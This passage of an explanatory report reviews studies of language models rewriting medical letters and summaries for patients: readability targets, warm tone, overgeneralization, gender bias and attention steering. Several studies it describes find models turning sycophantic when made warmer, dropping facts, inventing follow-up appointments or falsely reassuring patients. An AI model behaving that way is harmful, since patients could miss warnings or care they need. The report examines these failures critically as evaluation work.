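The account gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell whether such errors occur in one letter in five or one in a hundred. The best model depended on the criterion. A three-billion-parameter Llama model had the best overall balance, while RigoChat, with seven billion, did better on quality and readability. The university's researchers conclude that people still have to check the texts.

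A Swiss hospital got poor results from small models without extra training. In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) ran open-weight models with eight to 24 billion parameters on the computers of Lausanne University Hospital, where rules on patient data prevented the use of cloud services. The models rewrote 14 discharge letters in patient-friendly French, and two clinicians generally rated the results from dissatisfied to neutral. A hospital could steer models like these through their activations, but it would be starting with models whose drafts generally didn't satisfy clinicians.

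### Training a model to hit a requested grade

*Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a 2026 review of 31 studies, found that language models consistently improved readability scores but often missed the target grade level. GPT models had particular trouble reaching fifth grade, the lowest target. GPT-4 was not consistently better at this than the older GPT-3.5, so switching to a newer model may not fix the problem.

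Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MedReadCtrl*, trained a model to follow such requests. They started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and about 12,000 pairs of inputs and suitable outputs, such as a medical term and its plain definition. They scored texts with four readability formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, and averaged the results into a single grade. The instruction for each pair asks for an output with a readability score around a given number. After this training, the model can respond to any grade from 1 to 12 that a user puts in the prompt. Only the use of that number in the prompt, not the training, counts as steering in the sense used here.

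The next table shows how far the outputs were from the requested grade on average.

| Test material | MedReadCtrl | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical terms to define | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Medical transcription reports | 1.74 | 1.91 |
| Sentences from patient records | 2.88 | 3.57 |
| Overall | 2.00 | 2.36 |

MedReadCtrl also came closer to the target than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, while the output of the Llama model without this training hardly varied with the requested grade. All the differences from GPT-4 are statistically significant, but most are small in practice. A patient would not notice a difference of a fifth of a grade. With an average error of two grades, a request for sixth-grade text could easily produce fourth- or eighth-grade text. If the original is at eleventh grade, a two-grade error is a miscalibration of 2/5, or 0.4, on Chang and colleagues' measure.

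The NYU prompt landed within about half a grade of its target most of the time, but differences between the tests make MedReadCtrl look worse by comparison than it should. The NYU team tuned its prompt for one grade and measured whole documents. Much of the MedReadCtrl material is single terms and sentences, where one long word can change the grade by several points, as "probably" did above. Tran, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the usual formulas may not suit fragmented clinical notes.

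(Their paper also prints the Reading Ease formula under the name of the Flesch-Kincaid grade. This is probably a slip in the text. Reading Ease scores are often 50 or more, and an average that included them would be much further from the target than two grades.)

### Whether the meaning survived

Tran, Yao and colleagues checked the meaning in two ways, first by counting the words and phrases that the outputs shared with reference texts. MedReadCtrl mostly beat the other models on these metrics, but an output that changed "no history of bleeding" to "history of bleeding" would still share three of the four words with the reference.

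In the second, more informative check, two medical experts, both co-authors of the paper, scored outputs for 30 medical texts at four grade levels without knowing which model had produced them. No patients took part. On a scale from 1 to 5, MedReadCtrl averaged 4.61 for accuracy and GPT-4 4.33. The experts preferred MedReadCtrl in 71.7% of comparisons and GPT-4 in 23.3%.

MedReadCtrl and GPT-4 were both less accurate in the simplest texts, which are written for the readers least able to notice a mistake. Averaged over the three medical datasets, MedReadCtrl's accuracy score fell from 4.80 at eighth grade to 4.33 at second grade, and GPT-4's fell from 4.42 to 4.13. These figures are rough because there were only ten texts per dataset.

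The paper admits to some distortions. At one point the model turned "increasing chest pain episodes" into "he gets hurt in his chest a lot", which suggests injuries instead of possible heart trouble. But several of the examples that Tran, Yao and colleagues present as successes also change the content:

- For an X-ray of the spinal cord with injected dye, the second-grade version is "A special picture of the spine that helps doctors see inside". The dye is gone, which matters to a patient who has reacted badly to it before.
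- For a cough with streaks of blood, the model wrote that the "yucky stuff" might have "a little bit of red in it". A patient may not realize that this means blood, which is a reason to call a doctor.
- For "I will check back in three months", the eleventh-grade version adds that the appointment will be used to decide on changes to the treatment plan. The source says nothing about this, so by the definitions in the first section it is a hallucination.

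The last example shows that raising the reading grade is also risky. To make a short sentence sound more advanced, the model has to add something, which may be new medical content.

### Comparisons with human writers

Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reported in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* that 40.6% of the statements in human-written plain-language summaries of cancer research were hallucinations, compared with 9.6% in scientific summaries written by models. People seem less reliable than models on these figures.

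The human and model texts are of different kinds and cover different articles. The human writers had to add explanations because they were writing for the public, while the models were condensing research for specialists and had little need to. The models' scientific summaries were no easier to read than the abstracts they came from, with a median Reading Ease of 24.1 against 25.5.

The method also penalized explanations. Five language models checked each statement against the article's title and abstract, and a statement counted as a hallucination if at least three of them found no support there. A writer who explained that the prostate is a gland below the bladder would have added a hallucination, as would one who quoted a correct result from the body of the paper. Pakull and colleagues would count such an addition as an error only if it was wrong or irrelevant. Stenzl and colleagues think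 that added context probably explains the higher hallucination rate among human writers.

A fair comparison would have people and models write plain-language summaries of the same articles, and would check both against the full text. Stenzl and colleagues had models write plain-language summaries, but the 9.6% does not cover them. Those summaries scored as easier to read than the human ones (a median Reading Ease of 42.3 against 28.8), but this does not show that they were more accurate. Some of the authors work for the drug company Pfizer or the research-software company Digital Science.

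A study from Stony Brook University in New York gives stronger support to model-written summaries, though again not to patient versions. Newsday's *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* (Spangler, 2026) reports that doctors compared discharge summaries by GPT-5.2 with those by physicians for 60 cases, mostly long hospital stays. The reviewers preferred the model's version 95% of the time, found fewer clinically relevant omissions in it, and judged it easier to understand and to explain to patients and caregivers.

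GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so this result is more relevant to current systems than the older GPT-4 studies. In the earlier UCSF study, doctors had no overall preference and found more omissions in the model's summaries. The improvement is probably real, although the Stony Brook team also chose longer, more complicated stays, where a tired doctor reading weeks of notes is more likely to miss something.

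The reviewers' preference was much more one-sided than their safety ratings, which showed no significant difference between the two sets of summaries in how likely errors were to cause harm or how serious the harm would be. One of the researchers told Newsday that the model summarizes in a way that "won't miss things", which overstates a finding of fewer omissions. A doctor's opinion that a summary would be easy to explain to a patient also doesn't show whether the patient understands it.

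### Tests of readers' understanding

Patients' ratings of how easy a report is to understand don't show whether they understood it correctly, either. *AI will make medical scan reports twice as easy for patients* (Health Tech World, 2026) describes a review of 38 studies in which patients rated simplified radiology reports almost twice as easy to understand as the originals. But a patient may find a sentence calling a spot on the lung "completely harmless" very clear even if it is wrong. To measure understanding, researchers have to ask questions with right and wrong answers.

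In a Turin study, *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) compared an invented Italian letter with a version that GPT-4 had rewritten for clarity. Adults recruited online each read one version and answered questions about the diagnosis, treatment, tests and follow-up. The median score was 4 out of 5 for the rewritten letter and 2 for the original. In a second experiment, with medical and nursing students and a longer letter, the medians were 4 out of 6 for the rewritten version and 3 for the original.

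The readability scores barely changed. On Gulpease, an Italian index that rises as a text gets easier, the first letter went from 49.9 to 48.6, slightly harder to read, and the second from 48.7 to 49.1. GPT-4 had followed instructions to organize the letter more clearly and explain things explicitly, and neither change necessarily shortens words or sentences. People understood the rewrite much better, but a hospital that judged it by its readability score would have rejected it.

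Readers without a healthcare background gained most in the online experiment. Their median rose from 1 to 3.5, while the median for readers with a healthcare background rose from 3 to 4. But the rewritten letters did not help people identify the date of the follow-up appointment in either experiment. Perhaps simpler prose does not make a date easier to find, in which case the letter's layout may matter more than its language.

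The main weakness is that each experiment used a single letter, so the size of the gain may depend on how bad that letter was. The researchers also assigned people to groups by whether their age was odd or even, which is less rigorous than random assignment, and about a quarter of the online participants did not finish the questions. The advantage would disappear if all the missing readers of the new letter had scored 0 and all the missing readers of the old one had scored 5, but that is very unlikely, since similar shares dropped out of both groups.

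The benefit may be smaller when patients already have a good plain-language text. *No overall differences in breast cancer patients' perception and comprehension* (2026) randomly assigned 133 patients in Croatia to plain-language summaries by ChatGPT or by Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. The two were equivalent for comprehension, trust and clarity. The summaries covered research on exercise and psychological support rather than the patients' own records. A paediatric emergency trial, covered in a later section, found no gain in families' understanding.

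*Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring facts and understanding together. Four doctors listed 24 things a patient should learn from each of three discharge letters, such as changes in medicines and warning signs. Then 48 actors trained to play patients read the original letter and a GPT-4 version, in random order, and answered open questions. They could look back at the text, as a patient at home could.

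| Answers | Original letter | GPT-4 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fact fully reported | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Fact partly reported | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Fact not reported | 34.8% | 24.3% |

The improvement was largest for medicines, where the share of fully reported facts rose from 50.8% to 66.9%. It was smallest for advice on lifestyle and managing the disease. Even with the simpler letter, readers failed to report about a quarter of the facts. The readers were used to playing patients, and most of those whose education is known had a university degree, so real patients who are ill and worried might do worse.

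The table leaves out some of the harm. GPT-4 dropped five of the 72 facts from its letters, and Holderried and colleagues excluded those five from the results for both versions. This is reasonable for a study of how well people understand what is on the page, but a patient can't learn the missing facts from the letter.

By a rough calculation, including the five facts would cut the GPT-4 letter's advantage from 7.2 percentage points to about 4. If the actors were spread evenly over the three letters, these facts would add about 80 answers for each version. All 80 would count as not reported for the GPT-4 letter, which would lower its share of fully reported facts from 45.7% to about 42.5%. The original's share would stay at 38.5% if its readers fully reported these facts as often as the others.

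## Warm and confident tone in medical text

A hospital could ask the model for a warmer tone to make its letters kinder, or a more direct tone to make them clearer. The model may then play down bad news in the first case or leave out uncertainty in the second. Researchers have tested warmth mostly on question answering and certainty mostly on summaries of medical research, so neither set of results applies directly to summaries of a patient's record.

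### Models retrained to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They then retrained five models, from an eight-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to write like the rewritten replies. The study is a thorough test of how a warm tone affects accuracy, although it used retraining rather than steering.

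The researchers asked each model the same questions before and after retraining. The medical questions came from an exam and were reworded as if the user were asking about a relative.

| Questions | Rise in errors, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical exam | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The average rise was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and harder conditions.

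The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user's question included a sentence expressing sadness. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the gap was 11 points, because the warm models were more sycophantic.

Retraining in any style can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The researchers conclude that warmth probably caused the damage.

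Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They argue that the right comparison is a model retrained on the original replies, with no change of tone. Their percentages of correct answers on two medical tests are below.

| Model and test | Before retraining | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 |
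| Llama 3.1 8B, Medical-o1 | 43 | 42 | 41 |
| Qwen3 8B, MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| Qwen3 8B, Medical-o1 | 49 | 37 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Medical-o1 | 47 | 37 | 37 |

Retraining on the original replies lowered scores on these tests by an average of 6.3 points, and retraining on the warm ones lowered them by 7.0. About nine-tenths of the drop therefore occurred without added warmth.

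Both studies may be right if retraining itself causes most of the damage in small models and warmth matters more in large ones. Shi and colleagues used only small models and about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, and learning to imitate an older chatbot could make a newer model worse in any tone. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold test only on larger models, and their smallest model was the only one to lose general knowledge after warmth training.

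The definition of warmth matters too. In the 2025 preprint of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the instructions for rewriting the replies were to keep all factual details the same, but also to offer "sincere reassurance" and validate the user's feelings. A model that learns to reassure everyone will sometimes reassure people who have good reason to worry. A hospital could define warmth more narrowly, such as addressing the patient politely and acknowledging that a result may be worrying.

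### Warmth from a prompt alone

Most hospitals would add warmth through the prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by putting the same warmth instructions in the system prompt of three of the original models. Accuracy fell less than it did after retraining, and less consistently across models and tasks. But when the user stated a false belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 percentage points in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and up to 12 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

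Shi and colleagues found that the effect of a warm prompt depends heavily on the model and the task. A prompt asking for warmth in every reply cut the small Llama model's accuracy on Medical-o1 from 43% to 22%. The same prompt raised the model's score on school mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed instructions also helped it reason. GPT-4o mini got worse at mathematics as the prompts got warmer, but a prompt that asked for warmth only in response to emotional content avoided nearly all of that loss.

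*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found similar variation among 13 open-weight models prompted to adopt agreeable personalities. Some became much more sycophantic, while others did not change or became less so.

It is also hard to tell whether a prompt has made the text warmer. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) scored the sentiment of medical answers written with and without a request for empathy. The request raised the share of negative or very negative answers from 8% to 20% for Claude and lowered it from 36% to 32% for GPT-5. Sentiment is a poor measure of empathy, since "I'm sorry that you are in pain" is kind but may score as negative.

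### Adding warmth to an existing text

These accuracy tests may overstate the risk for summaries, since a model summarizing a record is given the facts, and a record rarely contains a user's mistaken belief. But an AI scribe works from a conversation. If a patient who has just heard about the lung nodule says "So it's nothing, then", a sycophantic model could put that in the letter.

*From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of warmth with a fixed source. It used 163 short replies that doctors had sent to patients after prostate cancer surgery. The researchers asked four models to make the replies more empathetic without changing the meaning, then used a program to split the original and edited messages into single facts and compare them.

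Gemini 2.5 Flash kept about 92% of the 934 medical facts in the original replies, and the three smaller models kept 78% to 80%. The models also added facts. In Gemini's edited messages, 9.5% of the facts had no support in the doctor's reply, compared with 21% to 25% for the other models.

The program was somewhat too strict. When two researchers checked the facts it had flagged in one smaller model's edits, they agreed with 73% of the losses and 84% of the additions. If only the confirmed errors are counted, that model lost about 15% of the original facts, and about 18% of the facts in its edited messages were unsupported additions.

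Two urologists reviewed the same model's edits without seeing the program's results and flagged 32 of the 163 messages.

| Problem | Messages |
|---|---|
| Follow-up that the doctor had not suggested | 13 |
| Clinical assumption or inaccuracy | 11 |
| False reassurance or needless alarm | 4 |
| Unnecessary advice | 4 |

Only four of these problems were about tone itself. More often, the model offered something the doctor had not, such as an extra check-up. Such an offer sounds caring, but the patient may wait for an appointment that nobody has booked.

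Asking for more warmth made unsupported additions more common. When the prompt asked Gemini for "empathic" messages, 9% of the facts were unsupported. This rose to 20% for "high empathic" and 22% for "extreme empathic", while the share of original facts that the messages kept stayed about the same. Sentiment steering also led models to invent facts that suited the requested tone.

Short messages were riskier to edit than long ones. One model's edits of long replies were 88% supported by the source, compared with 65% for short replies. Luo and colleagues suggest that models treat a brief message as incomplete and add material to complete it. Hospital notes are often very brief, so asking a model to make them warmer could also introduce unsupported material.

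*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review of studies of empathy, recommends this kind of editing because the clinician supplies the medical content and the model only refines the tone. Editing preserved far more of the doctor's facts than having a model answer the patient from scratch. But the urologists' findings show that a model asked to change only the tone may change more than that.

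### Overgeneralized summaries of medical research

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examines whether summaries make broader claims than their sources. It compares 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three kinds of change.

| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a specific result to a general claim | At two doses, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group |
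| From past to present tense | Drinking coffee did not cause significantly more extra heartbeats | Drinking coffee does not significantly increase extra heartbeats |
| From a finding to advice | The results support a Mediterranean diet for people with heart disease | These patients should consider the diet |

A summary counted as an overgeneralization if it contained at least one such claim and its source had none. This is a strict standard. The coffee example is ordinary English for a result that people expect to last, and it would mislead few readers. The dulaglutide example is more serious because it omits the doses and the time limit, turning the result of one trial into a general statement about safety.

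The next table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a general claim, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. Twenty of the abstracts already contained such a claim.

| Model | Plain request | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
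| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made every model in the table worse except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies might make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. A simpler explanation may be that the accuracy prompt led to longer summaries, which had more chances to include a general claim. The statistical analysis did not adjust for length. The prompt also didn't define a change of tense or scope as an inaccuracy.

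Lowering the software's temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely tokens, helped. At zero, the most predictable setting, the odds of a general claim were 76% lower than at 0.7. A hospital using a finished product may not be able to change the temperature.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who summarize medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they made general claims. The abstract describes the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely than the experts' to contain such claims, but 4.85 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when the event is common. Suppose 30% of the experts' summaries contained a general claim. The odds would be 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and multiplying by 4.85 gives 2.08, which corresponds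 to 68% of the models' summaries, a little over twice the experts' rate. That is still a large difference, but the experts were specialists writing for other doctors, and a press office might make such claims more often than they did.

Most of the newer models in the study overgeneralized more than the older ones, but the newest date from early 2025, so this is weak evidence about models released since then.

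### The word "likely" in a patient's record

Overgeneralization and lost uncertainty are different errors. Peters and Chin-Yee measured how widely claims applied, and many of the broad claims they found still contained words like "suggests" or "may". In a letter about one patient, how certain a claim sounds matters more. A single sentence can contain both errors, as these versions of "7 mm lung nodule, likely benign" show.

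| Wording | Change to the claim |
|---|---|
| "The spot is probably harmless." | None |
| "The spot is harmless." | Removes the doubt |
| "Small spots like this are harmless." | Removes the doubt and applies the claim to other people |
| "We are confident that the spot is harmless." | Adds confidence that nobody recorded |

Suppose that when radiologists write "likely benign" about a nodule, they are right 95% of the time (the figure is made up). Out of 1,000 patients with this report, 50 have an early cancer. A letter that calls the nodule "harmless" is right for 950 patients, so hardly anyone will complain. But it gives the other 50 a reason to skip the follow-up scan that would find their cancer.

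The third version is what Peters and Chin-Yee call a generic, a claim about a whole category with no number attached. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such claims differently. A doctor may read "small spots like this are harmless" as a rule with exceptions, while a patient may read it as a guarantee. Doctors who check a letter could therefore approve a sentence that misleads the patient.

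A request for either warmth or directness could produce "The spot is harmless", because the sentence is both comforting and short. To prevent this, a prompt could tell the model to keep every expression of doubt and include the reason for any follow-up. This instruction is more specific than asking the model to be accurate, but a hospital would still have to test it.

### Asking for warmth and accuracy together

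There is some evidence that a model can be both warm and accurate, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer reduces its accuracy. Luo and colleagues wrote a stricter editing prompt after an expert reviewed their first results. On a subset of messages, Gemini's edits with this prompt kept 99% of the doctor's facts, compared with 95% for the first prompt, and the original message supported 93% of the facts in the edits, compared with 89%. The stricter edits sounded less warm, but model judges still rated them warmer than the doctor's message in over 90% of comparisons.

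The evidence for the stricter prompt is thin, because the subset appears to contain only 14 messages, all general questions that did not depend on the patient's record. The model judges also agreed only moderately with three patients who rated a sample of messages.

A larger test covered more recent models but did not involve summaries. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had eight models talk to a simulated user who kept pushing for a particular answer. Another model judged whether each of the eight gave in (sycophancy) and whether it ignored or distorted the user's feelings (coldness). The table gives failure rates for two of the models.

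| Model and failure | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Prompt for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, coldness | 5.5% | 41.8% | 1.8% or less |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, coldness | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

In this study, unlike the overgeneralization study, asking for accuracy worked as intended. It reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but it also made the models colder. A prompt asking for both accuracy and warmth was tested on four models, and in all four it kept most of the reduction in sycophancy without making them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote this prompt to do well on their own scoring rules, so its results show what is possible under favourable conditions.

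A conversation in which the user argues for ten turns is very different from a discharge summary, but the results suggest that current models can follow instructions about both warmth and accuracy if the prompt spells out what each means. Even then, Gemini gave in to the user in about a quarter of the sycophancy tests.

Training a model to be both warm and accurate has had mixed results. Shi and colleagues trained three small models to use a warm tone for emotional support, a professional one for medical questions and a firm one when the user is wrong. The share of cases in which the Llama model resisted sycophancy rose from 3.7% to only 9.6%. On medical exam questions, all three models scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower than before. Training them to be warm all the time changed those scores by no more than 2 points in either direction, so matching the tone to the subject did not protect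 medical accuracy.

### What patients prefer

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,455 people, nearly all of them patients, at Duke University's health system. Respondents rated replies to invented patient messages on a five-point scale. They rated GPT-3.5's replies higher than doctors' replies, by 0.30 points for satisfaction and 0.43 for feeling cared for. The preference held across topics, including a possible cancer on a scan.

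Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when people were told that a computer, rather than the doctor, had written the reply. The effect is small, but it means people's reaction to a warm letter depends partly on who they think wrote it.

The model's replies also tended to be longer and more detailed, so the survey doesn't show that people preferred the warmer tone itself. *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (Samardzic, Curkovic et al., 2025) controlled for this in a Croatian emergency eye clinic. In the study, 129 patients received two discharge texts with the same facts and layout and a similar target length, one by a clinician and one by GPT-5, without being told which was which. The prompt asked GPT-5 to be "warm and clear, professional", yet patients rated its text lower for empathy, at 3.97 out of 5 against 4.30 for the clinician's. The clinician's text was preferred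 by 47 patients and GPT-5's by 43, while 39 had no preference.

So much of the caring impression that AI drafts make may come from their length and detail. But the Croatian prompt also banned the word "we" and any closing remark, both easy ways to make a letter sound kind. The models and settings differed too.

Simpler language can itself seem kinder. In *Improving Patient Communication by Simplifying AI-Generated Dental Radiology Reports With ChatGPT*, patients rated simplified dental X-ray reports as more respectful and considerate in tone than the originals. A hospital might therefore get some of the warmth it wants by having the AI explain the findings clearly, without also asking it to reassure patients.

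Clinicians may misjudge the tone patients want. *Information leaflets vs artificial intelligence* compared AI-written information about strokes with leaflets from charities. Clinicians and researchers found the leaflets more empathetic, but stroke survivors rated the two about the same. Tone also affects whether staff use a draft. In one pilot described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, staff used about 20% of the AI drafts for patient messages and named tone, accuracy and relevance among the barriers.

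## Emphasis in summaries of care records

A summary can play down a serious problem without containing a false statement or an unkind word, so emphasis is harder to check than readability or tone. One way to check it is to give a model two versions of a record that differ in one detail and compare the summaries. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) did this with real social care records, changing only the person's gender.

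### The same person as a man and as a woman

Social workers at a London council had written short descriptions of older people's needs. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, used 617 of them, 361 about women and 256 about men. He had Llama 3 write a second version of each with the person's gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". He excluded descriptions that would make no sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length.

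Four models then summarized both versions: BART and T5 from 2019, and Gemma and Llama 3 from 2024, with seven and eight billion parameters. Each model worked at six length limits, which makes 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* gives 29,616 as the number of pairs, but that is the number of summaries.)

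Rickman scored the sentiment of the summaries, counted words from four themes, and looked for individual words that were more common for one gender. He also checked the sentiment programs and dropped one because it gave different scores to original records that differed only in gender. Scores from the two he kept were barely correlated (0.09), but both rated Gemma's summaries more positive for women. A more positive score isn't necessarily good for the women, since leaving out health problems makes a summary sound more cheerful.

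| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. Gemma used about 5% more physical health words and 8% more mental health words for men than for women. Each column covers 3,702 summaries, so the gap in physical health is about one extra word in every five or six summaries. Individual summaries can still differ widely when the average gap is this small, and Rickman gives some examples from Gemma.

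| Summary of the man | Summary of the woman |
|---|---|
| "a complex medical history" | "living alone in a town house" |
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "unable to access the community" | "able to manage her daily activities" |
| "currently underweight" | "ongoing issues with inadequate food intake" |

Gemma also used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because it more often began women's summaries with phrases like "The text describes". Under a tight length limit, these openings leave less room for diagnoses, which may explain some of the gap in health words, though Rickman did not test this.

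Gemma listed more diagnoses for men mostly because it left diagnoses out of the women's summaries, not because it hallucinated extra ones for the men. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all the models, where a summary contained a diagnosis that was missing from the record.

A reviewer who saw only the woman's summary would probably approve it, because she did have "health complications" after her fall and whether to name them is a matter of judgement. That judgement is easier for a reviewer who also sees the man's summary, in which the same model, given the same facts, named all three conditions.

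One pair of summaries is weak evidence, since a model can write two different summaries of the same record by chance. Rickman's evidence is the pattern over thousands of pairs, which also appeared in about 400 invented case notes. His test for the themes treats every word as independent, but each model wrote six summaries of each record for each gender, so the test probably overstates the certainty. The result also doesn't show that Llama 3 is unbiased in general. The notes had at most 500 words, and Rickman cites other work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized Wikipedia content.

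Gemma and Llama 3 are now old models, and Digital Health notes that it is unclear which models councils use. But newer work also finds that gender affects medical answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites audits of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the answers of five proprietary models. Some of those changes could be random. An audit of answers alone can also miss the kind of bias Rickman found, because bias can appear in a model's free text even when its final answer stays the same (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026).

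### Highlighting a discharge note

Gemma's emphasis was accidental, but a hospital might want to control emphasis, for instance by marking the facts a summary should feature. Dehkordi, Perl and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes*, using 15 notes on heart patients in intensive care.

A program compared each note with a long list of cardiology phrases and highlighted every match in blue. The team had built the list from a standard medical vocabulary and added phrases from other notes. GPT-4o received the plain note with the prompt "Give me a short structured summary of this EHR note" (an EHR is an electronic health record). For the highlighted note, the prompt added "focusing on the highlighted information" and described the marking.

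| | Plain note | Highlighted note |
|---|---|---|
| Important facts kept, average | 88% | 96% |
| Important facts missing, all 15 notes | 62 of 513 | 21 of 513 |
| False statements | 3 | 2 |
| Facts under the wrong heading | 8 | 2 |
| Redundant or misleading headings | 30 | 4 |

Highlighting removed about two-thirds of the omissions without making the summaries longer on average. The summaries of thirteen notes improved, and those of the other two stayed the same. There were too few false statements to compare. One of them, in the summary of a plain note, is easy to miss. The summary changed "either aspiration pneumonia or" fluid in the lungs to pneumonia "and" fluid, which turns two possible explanations into two diagnoses.

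The study is less informative about emphasis than it seems. The summaries were only about a fifth shorter than the notes, so GPT-4o had to leave out little. In the example Dehkordi and colleagues print, the highlights cover nearly everything except some minor words. They don't report separately what happened to facts outside the highlights, although the method's main risk is to those facts. One of the researchers, a doctoral student in computer science, did all the rating. The study also didn't compare the method with random highlights or with a plain prompt that asked for every detail.

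The paper acknowledges that its program could miss something critical. In the invented record, a list of heart phrases would probably match "atrial fibrillation" and "apixaban" but might not match "lung nodule". The instruction telling the model what to focus on would then omit the nodule, which needs a repeat scan.

### Shifting attention inside the model

Highlighting text in the prompt works only if the model responds to the marks. Software with access to the model's internals can instead change its attention directly. For every token the model writes, its attention heads, which are units that run in parallel, each give every earlier token a weight, and each head's weights add up to 1. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) describes *post-hoc attention steering*, or PASTA. In some of the heads, this method multiplies the weights of the text the user did not highlight by a small number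 α, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose one attention head gives the heart diagnosis a weight of 0.5, the apixaban dose 0.3 and the repeat scan 0.2. A doctor highlights the scan, and the other two weights are multiplied by α = 0.1, which reduces them to 0.05 and 0.03. After all three are rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.18, 0.11 and 0.71. The scan now gets most of the attention, but the dose has lost nearly two-thirds of its share. Because the total is fixed, emphasising one fact in this way always reduces the attention given to the others.

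*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes SpotLight, a method that guarantees chosen text a minimum share of the model's attention. The paper applies it to instructions, so a hospital could in principle use it to strengthen an instruction such as "keep every dose".

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, change an earlier step of the calculation. The model holds a list of numbers for each token, called a key, and matches it against another list, the query, to decide how much attention the token gets. Their method, SEKA, finds directions in which keys shift when a passage becomes relevant to a question. It then strengthens that part of each highlighted key:

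k′ = k + gPk

Here k is the key, Pk is the part of the key along the relevant directions, and g sets how strongly that part is amplified. If the key is (2, 1), the relevant direction is (1, 0) and g is 0.5, the new key is (3, 1). With a query of (1, 1), the match score rises from 3 to 4. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score. Ignoring a scaling factor, the token's weight relative to the others becomes about 2.7 times as large.

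The table below compares the methods on two tasks. In the first, the prompt contains a fact that contradicts what the model learned in training, and the model should use the fact in the prompt. In the second, the model has to name a person's occupation from a long biography. The figures are percentages of correct answers. "Asterisks" means putting ** around the important text.

| Model and task | No marks | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA |
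|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, conflicting facts | 45.0 | 57.7 | 97.2 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3 14B, conflicting facts | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 98.9 |
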